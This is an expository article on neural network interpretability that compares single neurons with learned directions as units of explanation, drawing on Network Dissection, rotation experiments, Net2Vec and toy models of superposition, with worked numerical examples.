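# Neurons or directions: choosing the unit of analysis in neural network interpretability, from TCAV to CRAFT

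## Neurons, directions and what it means to explain one

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixels' colour values and the last holds a score for each class. People chose what those two lists mean, but not what the lists in the hidden layers between them mean, where most of the computation happens. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the hidden layers have learned and how it affects the output.

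Interpreting a neural network requires choosing a unit to explain. The obvious candidate is a single neuron, one number in a layer's list of activations. Many researchers now prefer a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. This preference took hold in research on image classifiers and then on language models, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people gave up on neurons too early.

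### A layer as a space

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input, one for each neuron. Listed in order, they form a vector, so a layer with two neurons might produce (3, 4) for some image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the term "activation space" for all possible combinations of neuron activations. Each input corresponds to one point in this space, and each neuron corresponds to one axis.

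A direction is an arrow of length 1 in the same space. The reading along a direction is the sum of each activation times the matching entry of the direction (the dot product). If the activations are (3, 4), the reading along neuron 1's axis, the direction (1, 0), is 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3. The reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This direction mixes the two neurons, with somewhat more weight on neuron 2. Fixing the length at 1 keeps readings comparable, since an arrow twice as long would double the reading without any change in the network.

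This arithmetic treats (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) the same way. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, define a neuron as a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. In practice, though, neurons are easier to enumerate, because they are already part of the network and a researcher can go through them one by one. Even groups of neurons can be listed in principle, since n neurons form 2ⁿ groups. There are infinitely many directions, and the weights 0.6 and 0.8 appear nowhere in the network. A researcher has to find them, usually by fitting a classifier or some other added component to the activations. Mueller and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because the fitting procedure can itself affect the result.

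### Bases and dictionaries

One direction yields only one number, which is too little to describe a whole layer. A basis is a set of directions just large enough to describe every point of the space in exactly one way. The neuron axes form the neuron basis. Rotating both axes of the example through the same angle gives a rotated basis, for instance (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). On these new axes the activations (3, 4) become (5, 0), and the original values can be recovered by multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5. If (0.6, 0.8) happened to be the direction for stripes, a researcher using the rotated basis could read the stripes from one number instead of from two moderately active neurons.

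The axes of a rotated basis stay at right angles to each other, but the interesting directions may not be at right angles. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 edge-sensitive filters that differed in frequency, orientation and phase, and checked which standard algorithms could recover those three attributes from the activations alone. Principal component analysis, which requires directions at right angles, found frequency and phase but missed orientation. Independent component analysis, which doesn't have that requirement, found all three. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers, found none.

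This test is not enough to rank the algorithms, because the layer was synthetic and the researchers judged by eye whether a component showed an attribute. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, had the opposite experience with NMF on a real classifier, where its groups of neurons seemed to them more meaningful than groups found without the non-negativity constraint. Still, the test indicates that a learned basis comes partly from the algorithm and not only from the network.

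A dictionary drops the requirement that there be as many directions as neurons. It is a set of directions, its elements, which an algorithm learns from activations so that weighted sums of the elements approximate those activations. The weights for one input are its code. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, write this as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

where each row of A holds the activations for one input, the matching row of Z holds its code, and the columns of D are the dictionary elements. The size is up to the researcher. Colin and colleagues use dictionaries of only 10 elements. Arora and colleagues test dictionaries eight times as wide as the vectors they describe; these come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active elements at a time. The reason for wanting more directions than neurons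 is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

When a dictionary has more elements than the layer has neurons, the code is no longer unique. Suppose we add (0.6, 0.8) to the two neuron axes of the example. Now (3, 4) can be written as 3 of the first axis plus 4 of the second, as 5 of the new element, or as any of infinitely many mixtures. The algorithm needs a rule for picking one. The usual rule favours codes with few non-zero entries, so here it picks the new element alone. A direction's weight in the code can therefore differ from the activation measured along that direction. Here, neuron 1 has weight 0 in the code, although its activation is still 3.

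Using either neurons or dictionary elements as units also assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls this assumption fundamentally limiting, arguing that networks often represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle in language models, a shape that no single vector can capture.

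### What counts as a neuron

In the two-neuron example a neuron is easy to point at. In real architectures the word needs some care.

A convolutional network, the classic design for image classifiers, runs the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures one layer's activations as a cube, where two dimensions give the position and the third gives the channel, with one channel for each detector. A neuron in the narrowest sense is one cell of the cube. A layer can have tens of thousands of cells but only hundreds of channels. Because all the cells in a channel share the same weights, researchers mostly treat the whole channel as the neuron and average it over positions when they want one number per image. The activation vector then has one entry per channel.

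Nearly all language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each token's vector separately. In an MLP block, a matrix maps the stream vector to a longer one, typically four times as long, and a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. A second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to the stream's length, and the block adds it to the stream.

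A researcher can read activations in several places. Arora and colleagues distinguish the output of the attention blocks, the MLP activations (the long vector just before the down-projection), the MLP output (the short vector just after it) and the residual stream. Strictly speaking, a transformer's neurons are the entries of the MLP activations. The nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which makes their axes a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture singles out.

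In theory, the residual stream has no such basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that the stream's coordinates are special in trained models, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

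Researchers use the word "neuron" loosely. Mueller and colleagues also apply it to the coordinates of the MLP output, though they acknowledge that neurons in different locations often encode different types of features. So a claim that neurons are good or bad units of explanation means little without knowing where in the model its author measured them.

### Four things an explanation can do

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in the network that gives a single number for each input, including a neuron, a channel, a direction or a dictionary element. Explaining a unit can mean showing what activates it, naming it, locating it in the input, or measuring its effect on the output.

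The easiest way to show what activates a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate it most, called its maximally activating images. Synthetic feature visualisation creates a new image instead. An optimiser starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activation, under constraints that keep the image from filling with high-frequency noise.

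Photographs can mislead because they also contain whatever tends to accompany the true cause, and a synthetic image can mislead because it may show only one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron that responds mostly to fur in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The neuron's synthetic image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. But when the researchers had the optimiser produce several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, and the photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

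Naming a unit means giving it a short description, increasingly one written by a language model. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such units, one element from a dictionary of 32,768 has the machine-written label "mentions of grids or cubes of a particular small size, like 2x2". Any name leaves out some detail. GoogLeNet, for example, has several neurons that detect floppy ears with slightly different droop, length and surroundings, and "floppy ear" describes them all.

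A name can also be too broad or too narrow, and a poorly chosen test won't detect this. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the test measures the share of activating pictures that fit the name, "animal" scores as perfectly as "pet". "Dog" also gets a perfect score if the test instead measures the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron. Only a score that penalises both kinds of error, such as the overlap of the two sets divided by their union, singles out "pet".

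*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes a careful case, with seven arguments, that certain GoogLeNet neurons detect curves. One argument is that when a picture that activates one of these neurons is rotated, the neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Another is that setting the weights by hand produces much the same behaviour.

Locating a unit means finding where in the input it is active. A convolutional channel already has one activation per position, so laying those values over the image gives a heatmap. A saliency map looks similar, but it marks the pixels that most influenced the output, whichever units carried the influence. Both maps show a location without describing what matters there. Colin and colleagues separate the "where" question from the "what" question because a bright patch on a dog's ear, for example, doesn't show whether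 the ear's shape or its fur matters.

To measure a unit's effect, researchers use ablation. They remove the unit's contribution, run the rest of the network, and see how the output changes. For a neuron this means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Zero is simpler, but as Arora and colleagues note it may create activations unlike any that real inputs produce. If m is the output of interest, say the score for "zebra", z₁ the unit's natural value and z₂ its replacement, then the effect is

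m(z = z₁) − m(z = z₂)

which Mueller and colleagues, following the literature on causality, call the indirect effect. Running the network again for every unit is slow, so many researchers settle for an estimate: the unit's activation times the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

The estimate can give very different explanations depending on the choice of unit. With the earlier activations (3, 4), suppose that each extra unit of activation in neuron 1 raises the zebra score by 2 and each extra unit in neuron 2 lowers it by 1. Neuron 1 then contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and neuron 2 contributes 4 × (−1) = −4. Along (0.6, 0.8), the score changes at a rate of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so that direction contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2. The activation along the other axis of the rotated basis is 0, so that axis contributes nothing. Both accounts are correct and total 2, but the neuron basis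 shows two strong influences that partly cancel, while the rotated basis shows a single mild one.

The operations can also give quite different descriptions of units that serve the same task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes the neurons that Pythia-1b, a small language model, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Some are named for their inputs. These "plural detectors" are highly active on plural subjects, but no more active on singular subjects than on words that are not nouns. Others are named for their effects. "Pro-agreement" neurons promote the correct verb form, and "anti-agreement" neurons seem to oppose it.

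### Which vectors, and who chooses them

None of the four operations has to be applied to a neuron. *Visualizing Weights*, an article on reading the connections inside image classifiers, points out that feature visualisation works for any linear combination of neurons. With some adjustment, the same holds for names, heatmaps and ablation. Every neuron is itself a direction, so the dispute between neurons and directions is about which directions researchers should apply the operations to, and who chooses them.

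When the units of analysis are neurons, the architecture and training run determine them in advance. In TCAV (2018), a person chooses a direction by collecting examples of a concept such as stripes. In CRAFT (2023), an algorithm finds directions by factorising activations, without concept labels. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) takes a mixed approach, using an algorithm to find directions but building each one from a small group of existing neurons.

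## Are neuron axes better than arbitrary directions?

Every neuron is also a direction, so neurons deserve special treatment only if their axes are better than other directions. In an influential early test, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared neurons with random directions in image classifiers and found "no distinction" between them.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared neuron axes with random directions by looking at the images that activated each most strongly. For each neuron, it ranked images that the network had not seen in training by φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the activation vector for image x and eᵢ is the axis of neuron i. It then replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and ranked the images again. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, one neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one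 random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, gave similar results.

This is a weak test. Szegedy and colleagues themselves judged the images, and for MNIST they showed four neurons and four random directions with a caption for each. They didn't count how many directions looked coherent. They also looked only at the top images in each ranking, which, as they acknowledge, leaves the network's behaviour on all other images unexplained.

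Later work on BERT, a language model, suggests that this kind of coherence proves little. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a given direction. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that they found patterns for 80% of 25 coordinates and 82% of 33 random directions, but in only 14% of 29 randomly chosen sets of sentences. So the annotators weren't just imagining patterns everywhere, but finding a pattern didn't distinguish a coordinate from a random direction. This is probably because the inputs that most activate any direction tend to be close together in activation space, where neighbours resemble each other. The patterns also depended on which collection of sentences the researchers searched.

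### Counting concept detectors

A better test wouldn't depend on someone's impression of a few images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how well the image regions that activate each neuron match regions that people have outlined by hand. Its dataset, Broden, merges five image collections with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scenes and textures have one label for the whole image.

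The procedure treats each neuron, here a whole channel, as a possible detector of each concept. It first runs the Broden images through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position. For neuron k it sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labels and keeps the region above the threshold, which gives a mask Mₖ(x) for each image x. The score compares this mask with L_c(x), the region labelled with concept c:

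IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is the overlap score from the earlier pet example, here counted in pixels. Both sums run over all images that have at least one label from the same category as c.

Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 100 pixels are in both masks. The score is 100 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 100), or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues would call this neuron a lamp detector, because their cut-off is 0.04. It qualifies even though 90% of the pixels it marks aren't lamps, but the strict activation threshold makes high scores hard to reach. If a neuron marks 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the score can't exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel is right. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

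If a neuron passes the cut-off for several concepts, it counts as a detector only for the one with the highest score. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its neurons detect, so ten lamp detectors count as one.

To check the labels, the researchers asked online raters whether each one described the image patches that most activated the neuron. They included only neurons for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

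### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues could now test the claim of Szegedy and colleagues quantitatively. They took the 256 neurons of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million pictures of scenes. Then they drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates all 256 axes together while keeping them at right angles. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector, Qf(x) contains the same activations measured along the new axes. The number of unique detectors fell by 80% after the rotation. If most directions corresponded to some concept, the new axes would have detected different concepts, but about as many of them.

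The researchers also rotated the axes partway, using fractional powers Q^α with α between 0 (no rotation) and 1 (full rotation). The further they rotated the axes, the fewer detectors they found.

The rotation doesn't destroy any information. Call the rest of the network g, so that its output is g(f(x)), and define a new function g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). Feeding it the rotated activations r = Qf(x) gives

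g′(r) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

because Qᵀ undoes Q. In the earlier two-neuron example, Q turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), and Qᵀ turns it back into (3, 4) before the next layer uses it. The original and rotated networks therefore give the same output for every image, even though one has far fewer interpretable axes. A network's accuracy can't reveal whether its neurons are interpretable.

In a 2017 follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more versions of AlexNet, one trained on the scene collection Places365 and one on ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped more in the Places365 version, which had more detectors before the rotation.

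They also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations without being given Qᵀ. They froze the convolutional layers, inserted a random rotation, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The later layers apparently learn about as well when concepts don't line up with neurons.

One of their examples helps explain the 2013 result. After the rotation, the image patches that most activated the best axis for heads looked highly consistent. But the axis had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single neuron did. Someone who looked only at the top patches could easily have missed the difference.

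These rotation experiments all used AlexNet, but Zhou and colleagues also found many detectors in newer architectures, with the most in ResNet and the most per neuron in VGG. However, alignment with neurons seems to depend on details of training. AlexNet had far fewer detectors when trained with batch normalisation, which standardises activations, although its accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues' intuition is that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

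### Why training might favour the neuron axes

If the later layers can work with rotated activations, it is not obvious why concepts should line up with neurons in the first place. In a purely linear network they would have no reason to. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) illustrates this with two layers whose weight matrices are W₁ and W₂. For any rotation O,

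W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x

so one could rotate the first layer's output however one liked and adjust the second layer to match. A neuron in the first layer could then stand for anything.

A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, with the vector (3, −4) and the earlier rotated basis, whose axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which the rotation turns into (1.8, −2.4). Rotating first gives (−1.4, −4.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). A network that applied ReLU along the rotated axes would therefore compute something different. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem because their function g′ rotates the activations back before doing anything else, so they changed only the axes along which they read the activations, not the network's computation.

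This makes the neuron basis privileged in both convolutional networks and MLP blocks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee this. They regard a privileged basis only as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinearity causes the alignment. He designed activation functions that act along (and so privilege) axes other than the neurons' own, and used them to train small autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their input) on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small photographs. He then measured where the activations clustered by sweeping a cone through the planes between the privileged axes and counting the activation vectors inside it at each angle. In one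 network with 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions, the activations clustered around some of those directions, or their opposites, after training. He saw no clustering around the neuron axes when the activation function privileged other axes.

This is good evidence about the cause because Bird kept other likely influences, such as normalisation and the optimiser, as neutral as he could. But the networks were tiny, and a cluster of activations isn't necessarily a concept. Bird considers alignment across a whole dataset suggestive rather than conclusive on that point.

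A transformer's residual stream has, to a first approximation, no privileged basis, so a large feature should spread over many coordinates. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks, these extremes disappeared from the stream and performance stayed the same, so the model doesn't seem to need them. They tentatively blamed the optimiser, Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. Later, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reported supporting evidence from a language model with 12 million parameters, which had no privileged basis in its residual stream when trained with plain gradient descent.

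For a language model, the answer may depend on which coordinates a researcher tests. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared several sets of directions in GPT-2 medium's residual stream. One set contained the stream's own axes, and another contained the input weights of the MLP neurons, which are the directions those neurons read from the stream. For each concept, he picked the best single direction in each set and measured how well it separated words with the concept from words without it.

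The MLP neurons' input directions gave the best results for the vast majority of concepts. At one point in the model, the best of them recognised repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, compared with 63% for the best stream axis and 50% for guessing. At the same point, the figures for recognising the third-to-last token of a sentence were 62% and 59%. The MLP set was about four times as large, which gave it more chances to contain a good direction, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 31 points. The result fits with the sparse circuits that Arora and colleagues found among MLP neurons, although Kearney measured only whether a direction detects a concept, not whether the model uses that direction.

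*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests whether the axes of the residual stream carry more relevant information than random directions. It finds a subtle advantage, and describes the axes as neither arbitrary nor a set of cleanly interpretable concepts. It also cites 2026 work by Khosla and colleagues in which the axes of convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible alignment. One explanation it offers for this difference is that language models have to reuse the same activations for grammar, meaning and reasoning. If so, AlexNet's 80% drop is a poor predictor of how a language model would do on the same test.

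### Better than random is not best

It is tempting to conclude from the rotation experiment that researchers should explain neurons. Written out, the argument would go like this:

1. If concepts were equally easy to find along all directions, a random rotation would leave the number of unique detectors about the same.
2. In AlexNet's conv5, a random rotation removes 80% of them.
3. So the neuron axes are better than typical directions in that layer.
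4. If the neuron axes are better than typical directions, no other directions are better still.
5. So researchers should explain neurons.

Steps 1 to 3 are well supported, at least for AlexNet and the Broden concepts. Nothing in the experiment supports step 4, and Bau and colleagues don't claim it. They note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several neurons, an idea that a later method, Net2Vec, tested directly.

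Random directions are also a very weak baseline. After a random rotation in 256 dimensions, each new axis mixes all 256 neurons, with weights typically around 1/16 in size because their squares must sum to 1. Hardly anyone proposes to explain a mixture like that. Researchers who prefer directions usually mean a few related neurons added together, or a direction fitted to examples, and a random rotation will almost never produce either.

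A carefully chosen rotation would be a fairer comparison than a random one. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes an algorithm that searches, without concept labels, for a rotation in which each image position strongly activates only one or very few axes. Across several convolutional networks, the activations were more interpretable along these axes than along the neurons, according to extended versions of earlier interpretability measures. The new axes are still at right angles and there are no more of them than before, so the improvement can't come from having more directions, though it does depend on accepting those measures. The two results are compatible, since the neuron axes can be much better than a random rotation and still worse than a well-chosen one.

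In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with learned directions using a measure that needs no concept names. For each direction, they took the five images that activated it most and calculated their average similarity to each other. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which uses another neural network to estimate how alike two images look to people.

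They applied this index to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The layer has 256 neurons, and the main comparison used the same number of learned directions. The best directions came from k-means, which groups similar activation vectors and uses the centre of each group. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored lower than these but higher than the neurons.

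The advantage varies between neurons. Most sums of two neurons scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, though a good fraction scored higher. The neurons that were already most interpretable had the least to gain from being combined. Combining neurons can therefore make an explanation worse, and a researcher who has found an interpretable neuron may do best to analyze it on its own.

The index automates the judgement that Szegedy and colleagues made by eye, but it still considers only the top images. It may also favour K-means, which places its centres among activation vectors that are already alike. Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against a large set of human judgements. It predicted people's choices moderately well in early layers, scoring up to 0.71 where 0.5 is chance, so they kept to an early layer. But those judgements concerned a network trained on ImageNet rather than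 CIFAR-10.

A more serious difficulty is that k-means directions already beat neurons in an untrained network. Its weights are random and it has learned no concepts, so at least part of the advantage must come from the images and the architecture. Training did change the best predictor of which images would activate the directions, from simple properties such as colour to the class of the image. But the gap between neurons and directions is, on its own, weak evidence of what the network has learned.

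Network Dissection has the opposite weakness, since its results depend on a fixed list of concepts. It doesn't count a neuron as interpretable if the neuron reliably detects something missing from Broden. The closest available word can also mislead. People described one neuron as detecting horizontal lines, while the algorithm labeled it a crosswalk detector. Rotated axes might likewise respond to regularities that Broden has no word for, and the method would count them as uninterpretable. This may be acceptable to someone who wants explanations in ordinary words, but the 80% drop measures the loss of nameable concepts, and networks may use others.

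Comparing separately trained networks can test the neuron axes without a list of concepts. If the axes were arbitrary, two networks trained from different starting weights could learn much the same activation space but divide it among their neurons in unrelated ways. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares the individual neurons of such networks, and rotates the axes by varying amounts to see how much the match depends on them. The axes matched better than chance, even between networks with different architectures or training images. This supports the view that neurons are special in vision networks, and it can't be an artefact of Broden's vocabulary. But neurons that match across networks could still be hard to explain.

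The count of unique detectors doesn't show whether each neuron responds to only one concept either, because it keeps only the best label for each neuron. If one neuron detects only lamps and another detects lamps and something unrelated, the procedure may give both the same label. AlexNet could therefore lose 80% of its unique detectors under rotation even if many of its neurons responded to several concepts.

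## Why one neuron often mixes several concepts

Many neurons respond to several concepts, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in GoogLeNet that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers usually explain such neurons by saying that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and they usually conclude that they should look for directions instead. The existence of polysemantic neurons is not enough to support either the explanation or the conclusion.

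### Three separate claims

Discussions of mixed neurons often treat three different claims as one. Distributed coding means that a layer uses several neurons to represent one concept. Polysemanticity means that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition means that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong research note, distinguishes the last two.

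A layer with two neurons is enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose each concept has a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the concepts present.

| Concepts and their directions | Distributed coding | A neuron shared by several concepts | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels (0.6, 0.8) | yes | no | no |
| wheels (0.6, 0.8), fur (−0.8, 0.6) | yes | yes | no |
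| wheels (1, 0), fur (0, 1), stripes (−1, 0) | no | yes | yes |

When wheels are the only concept, the layer spreads it over two neurons, and neither neuron mixes concepts. Adding fur at a right angle to wheels makes both neurons polysemantic, but there are only as many concepts as neurons, and a rotated basis would separate the two concepts perfectly. In the last row, each concept uses only one neuron, but wheels and stripes both use neuron 1, pushing it in opposite directions.

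Superposition guarantees that some neurons are shared by several concepts, and this is the only implication among the three claims. If there are more concepts than neurons, and every concept affects at least one neuron, then at least two concepts must share a neuron. But not every neuron has to be shared (in the last row, neuron 2 responds only to fur), and the concepts that share a neuron may be related. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition, because they can also occur when a layer's concepts don't line up with its axes.

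### Do concepts need several neurons?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested whether a network encodes a concept across several neurons by comparing the best single neuron for the concept with a learned combination of neurons. They worked mainly with AlexNet and Broden, the labelled image dataset used in Network Dissection.

One task was to mark the pixels that a concept covers, for the 682 concepts with pixel labels. Neuron k counts as firing at a position if its activation Aₖ(x) exceeds Tₖ, the same strict threshold as in Network Dissection. Net2Vec learns a weight wₖ for each neuron, separately for each concept, and computes

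M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

at every position. The square bracket equals 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The mask contains the positions where M is above ½, which are those where the weighted sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur neuron and −3 for a sheep neuron. A position where only the fur neuron fires has a sum of 2 and belongs to the mask. If both neurons fire, the sum is −1 and the position stays out.

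The other task was to decide whether an image contains the concept. For this, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the neurons' average activations, without thresholding them, and adds a learned constant. Only these weights strictly define a direction in activation space, because the pixel task reduces each neuron to on or off before combining it with others.

On average, combinations did better than the best single neuron in both tasks, starting from the first layer. For some colours they scored up to four times as high, which is surprising for such simple concepts. Fong and Vedaldi also limited the combinations in AlexNet's conv5 layer to varying numbers of neurons with the largest absolute weights, then learned new weights for those. Classification stopped improving by about 50 neurons for most categories of concept, and by about 15 for scenes. In the pixel task, the scores peaked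 at about 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most concepts therefore seem to need several neurons, but only a small share of the 256 in conv5.

With ideal fitting, a combination of neurons can never do worse than the best single neuron on the images used to fit its 256 weights, because it can set that neuron's weight to 1 and the others to 0. Fong and Vedaldi therefore fitted the weights and chose the best single neuron on training images, then scored both on other images, where weights that merely reflected accidents of the training images would do badly. In conv5, the combination at least matched the best neuron for 88.1% of concepts in classification and 75.7% in the pixel task. Of the 133 concepts for which it lost in classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. Overfitting was a problem for rare concepts, but it can't explain why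 combinations won on new images for most of the others.

Even on held-out images, the comparison isn't completely fair. For many pictures of dogs or trains, the best single neuron never crosses its threshold, while a combination only needs some of its neurons to cross theirs. Part of the gain in the pixel task may come from that strict threshold. Combinations also did better in classification, which has no threshold, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A larger gap in the evidence is that a combination can reliably find dogs in new images even if the later layers never use that combination.

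How widely concepts spread across neurons also seems to depend on training. In versions of AlexNet trained on tasks such as tracking, without human labels, combining neurons improved the scores five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels.

Fong and Vedaldi then counted how often the same neuron was the best one for different concepts. In the pixel task, about 15% of the neurons in the first layer were the best for at least 20 concepts each, while an even split would have given each neuron about 11. But this count doesn't distinguish neurons that mix separate concepts from neurons that respond to something the concepts share. Neuron 66 in conv5 did well for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a farm animal. The learned weights also overlap for related concepts. Those for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81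 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Overlap between related concepts is expected, but it doesn't explain why one neuron would respond to both dog noses and metal poles.

### How two neurons can hold three concepts

Broden has more than four times as many concepts as conv5 has neurons, so the layer couldn't give each of them a neuron of its own. Whether a network can squeeze in the extra concepts, and at what cost, is the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list x of concept strengths into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

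h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Column i of W is the direction of concept i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each of these directions, and b adds an offset to each dot product before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the concepts the researchers defined as more important.

With three concepts and two hidden neurons, one solution is to place the concepts 120 degrees apart:

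W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If only concept 1 is present, x is (1, 0, 0) and the readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5). With b = 0, ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, so the network returns its input exactly. It does the same when only concept 2 or only concept 3 is present.

The network makes errors when concepts occur together. For (1, 1, 0), the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the network returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two concepts but at half their strength. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and the network returns (0, 0, 0).

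The hidden activations are

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

so neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to two of them. Both are polysemantic. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate each neuron most would miss this, because neuron 1 would look like a detector for concept 1 and neuron 2 like one for concept 2. Concept 3 would seem to be missing from the layer, although the network recovers it perfectly when it occurs alone.

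This hidden layer has no privileged basis, since no nonlinear function acts on h, but choosing different axes wouldn't separate the concepts. In two dimensions, an axis can be at a right angle to only one of the three concept directions, so it always responds to at least two.

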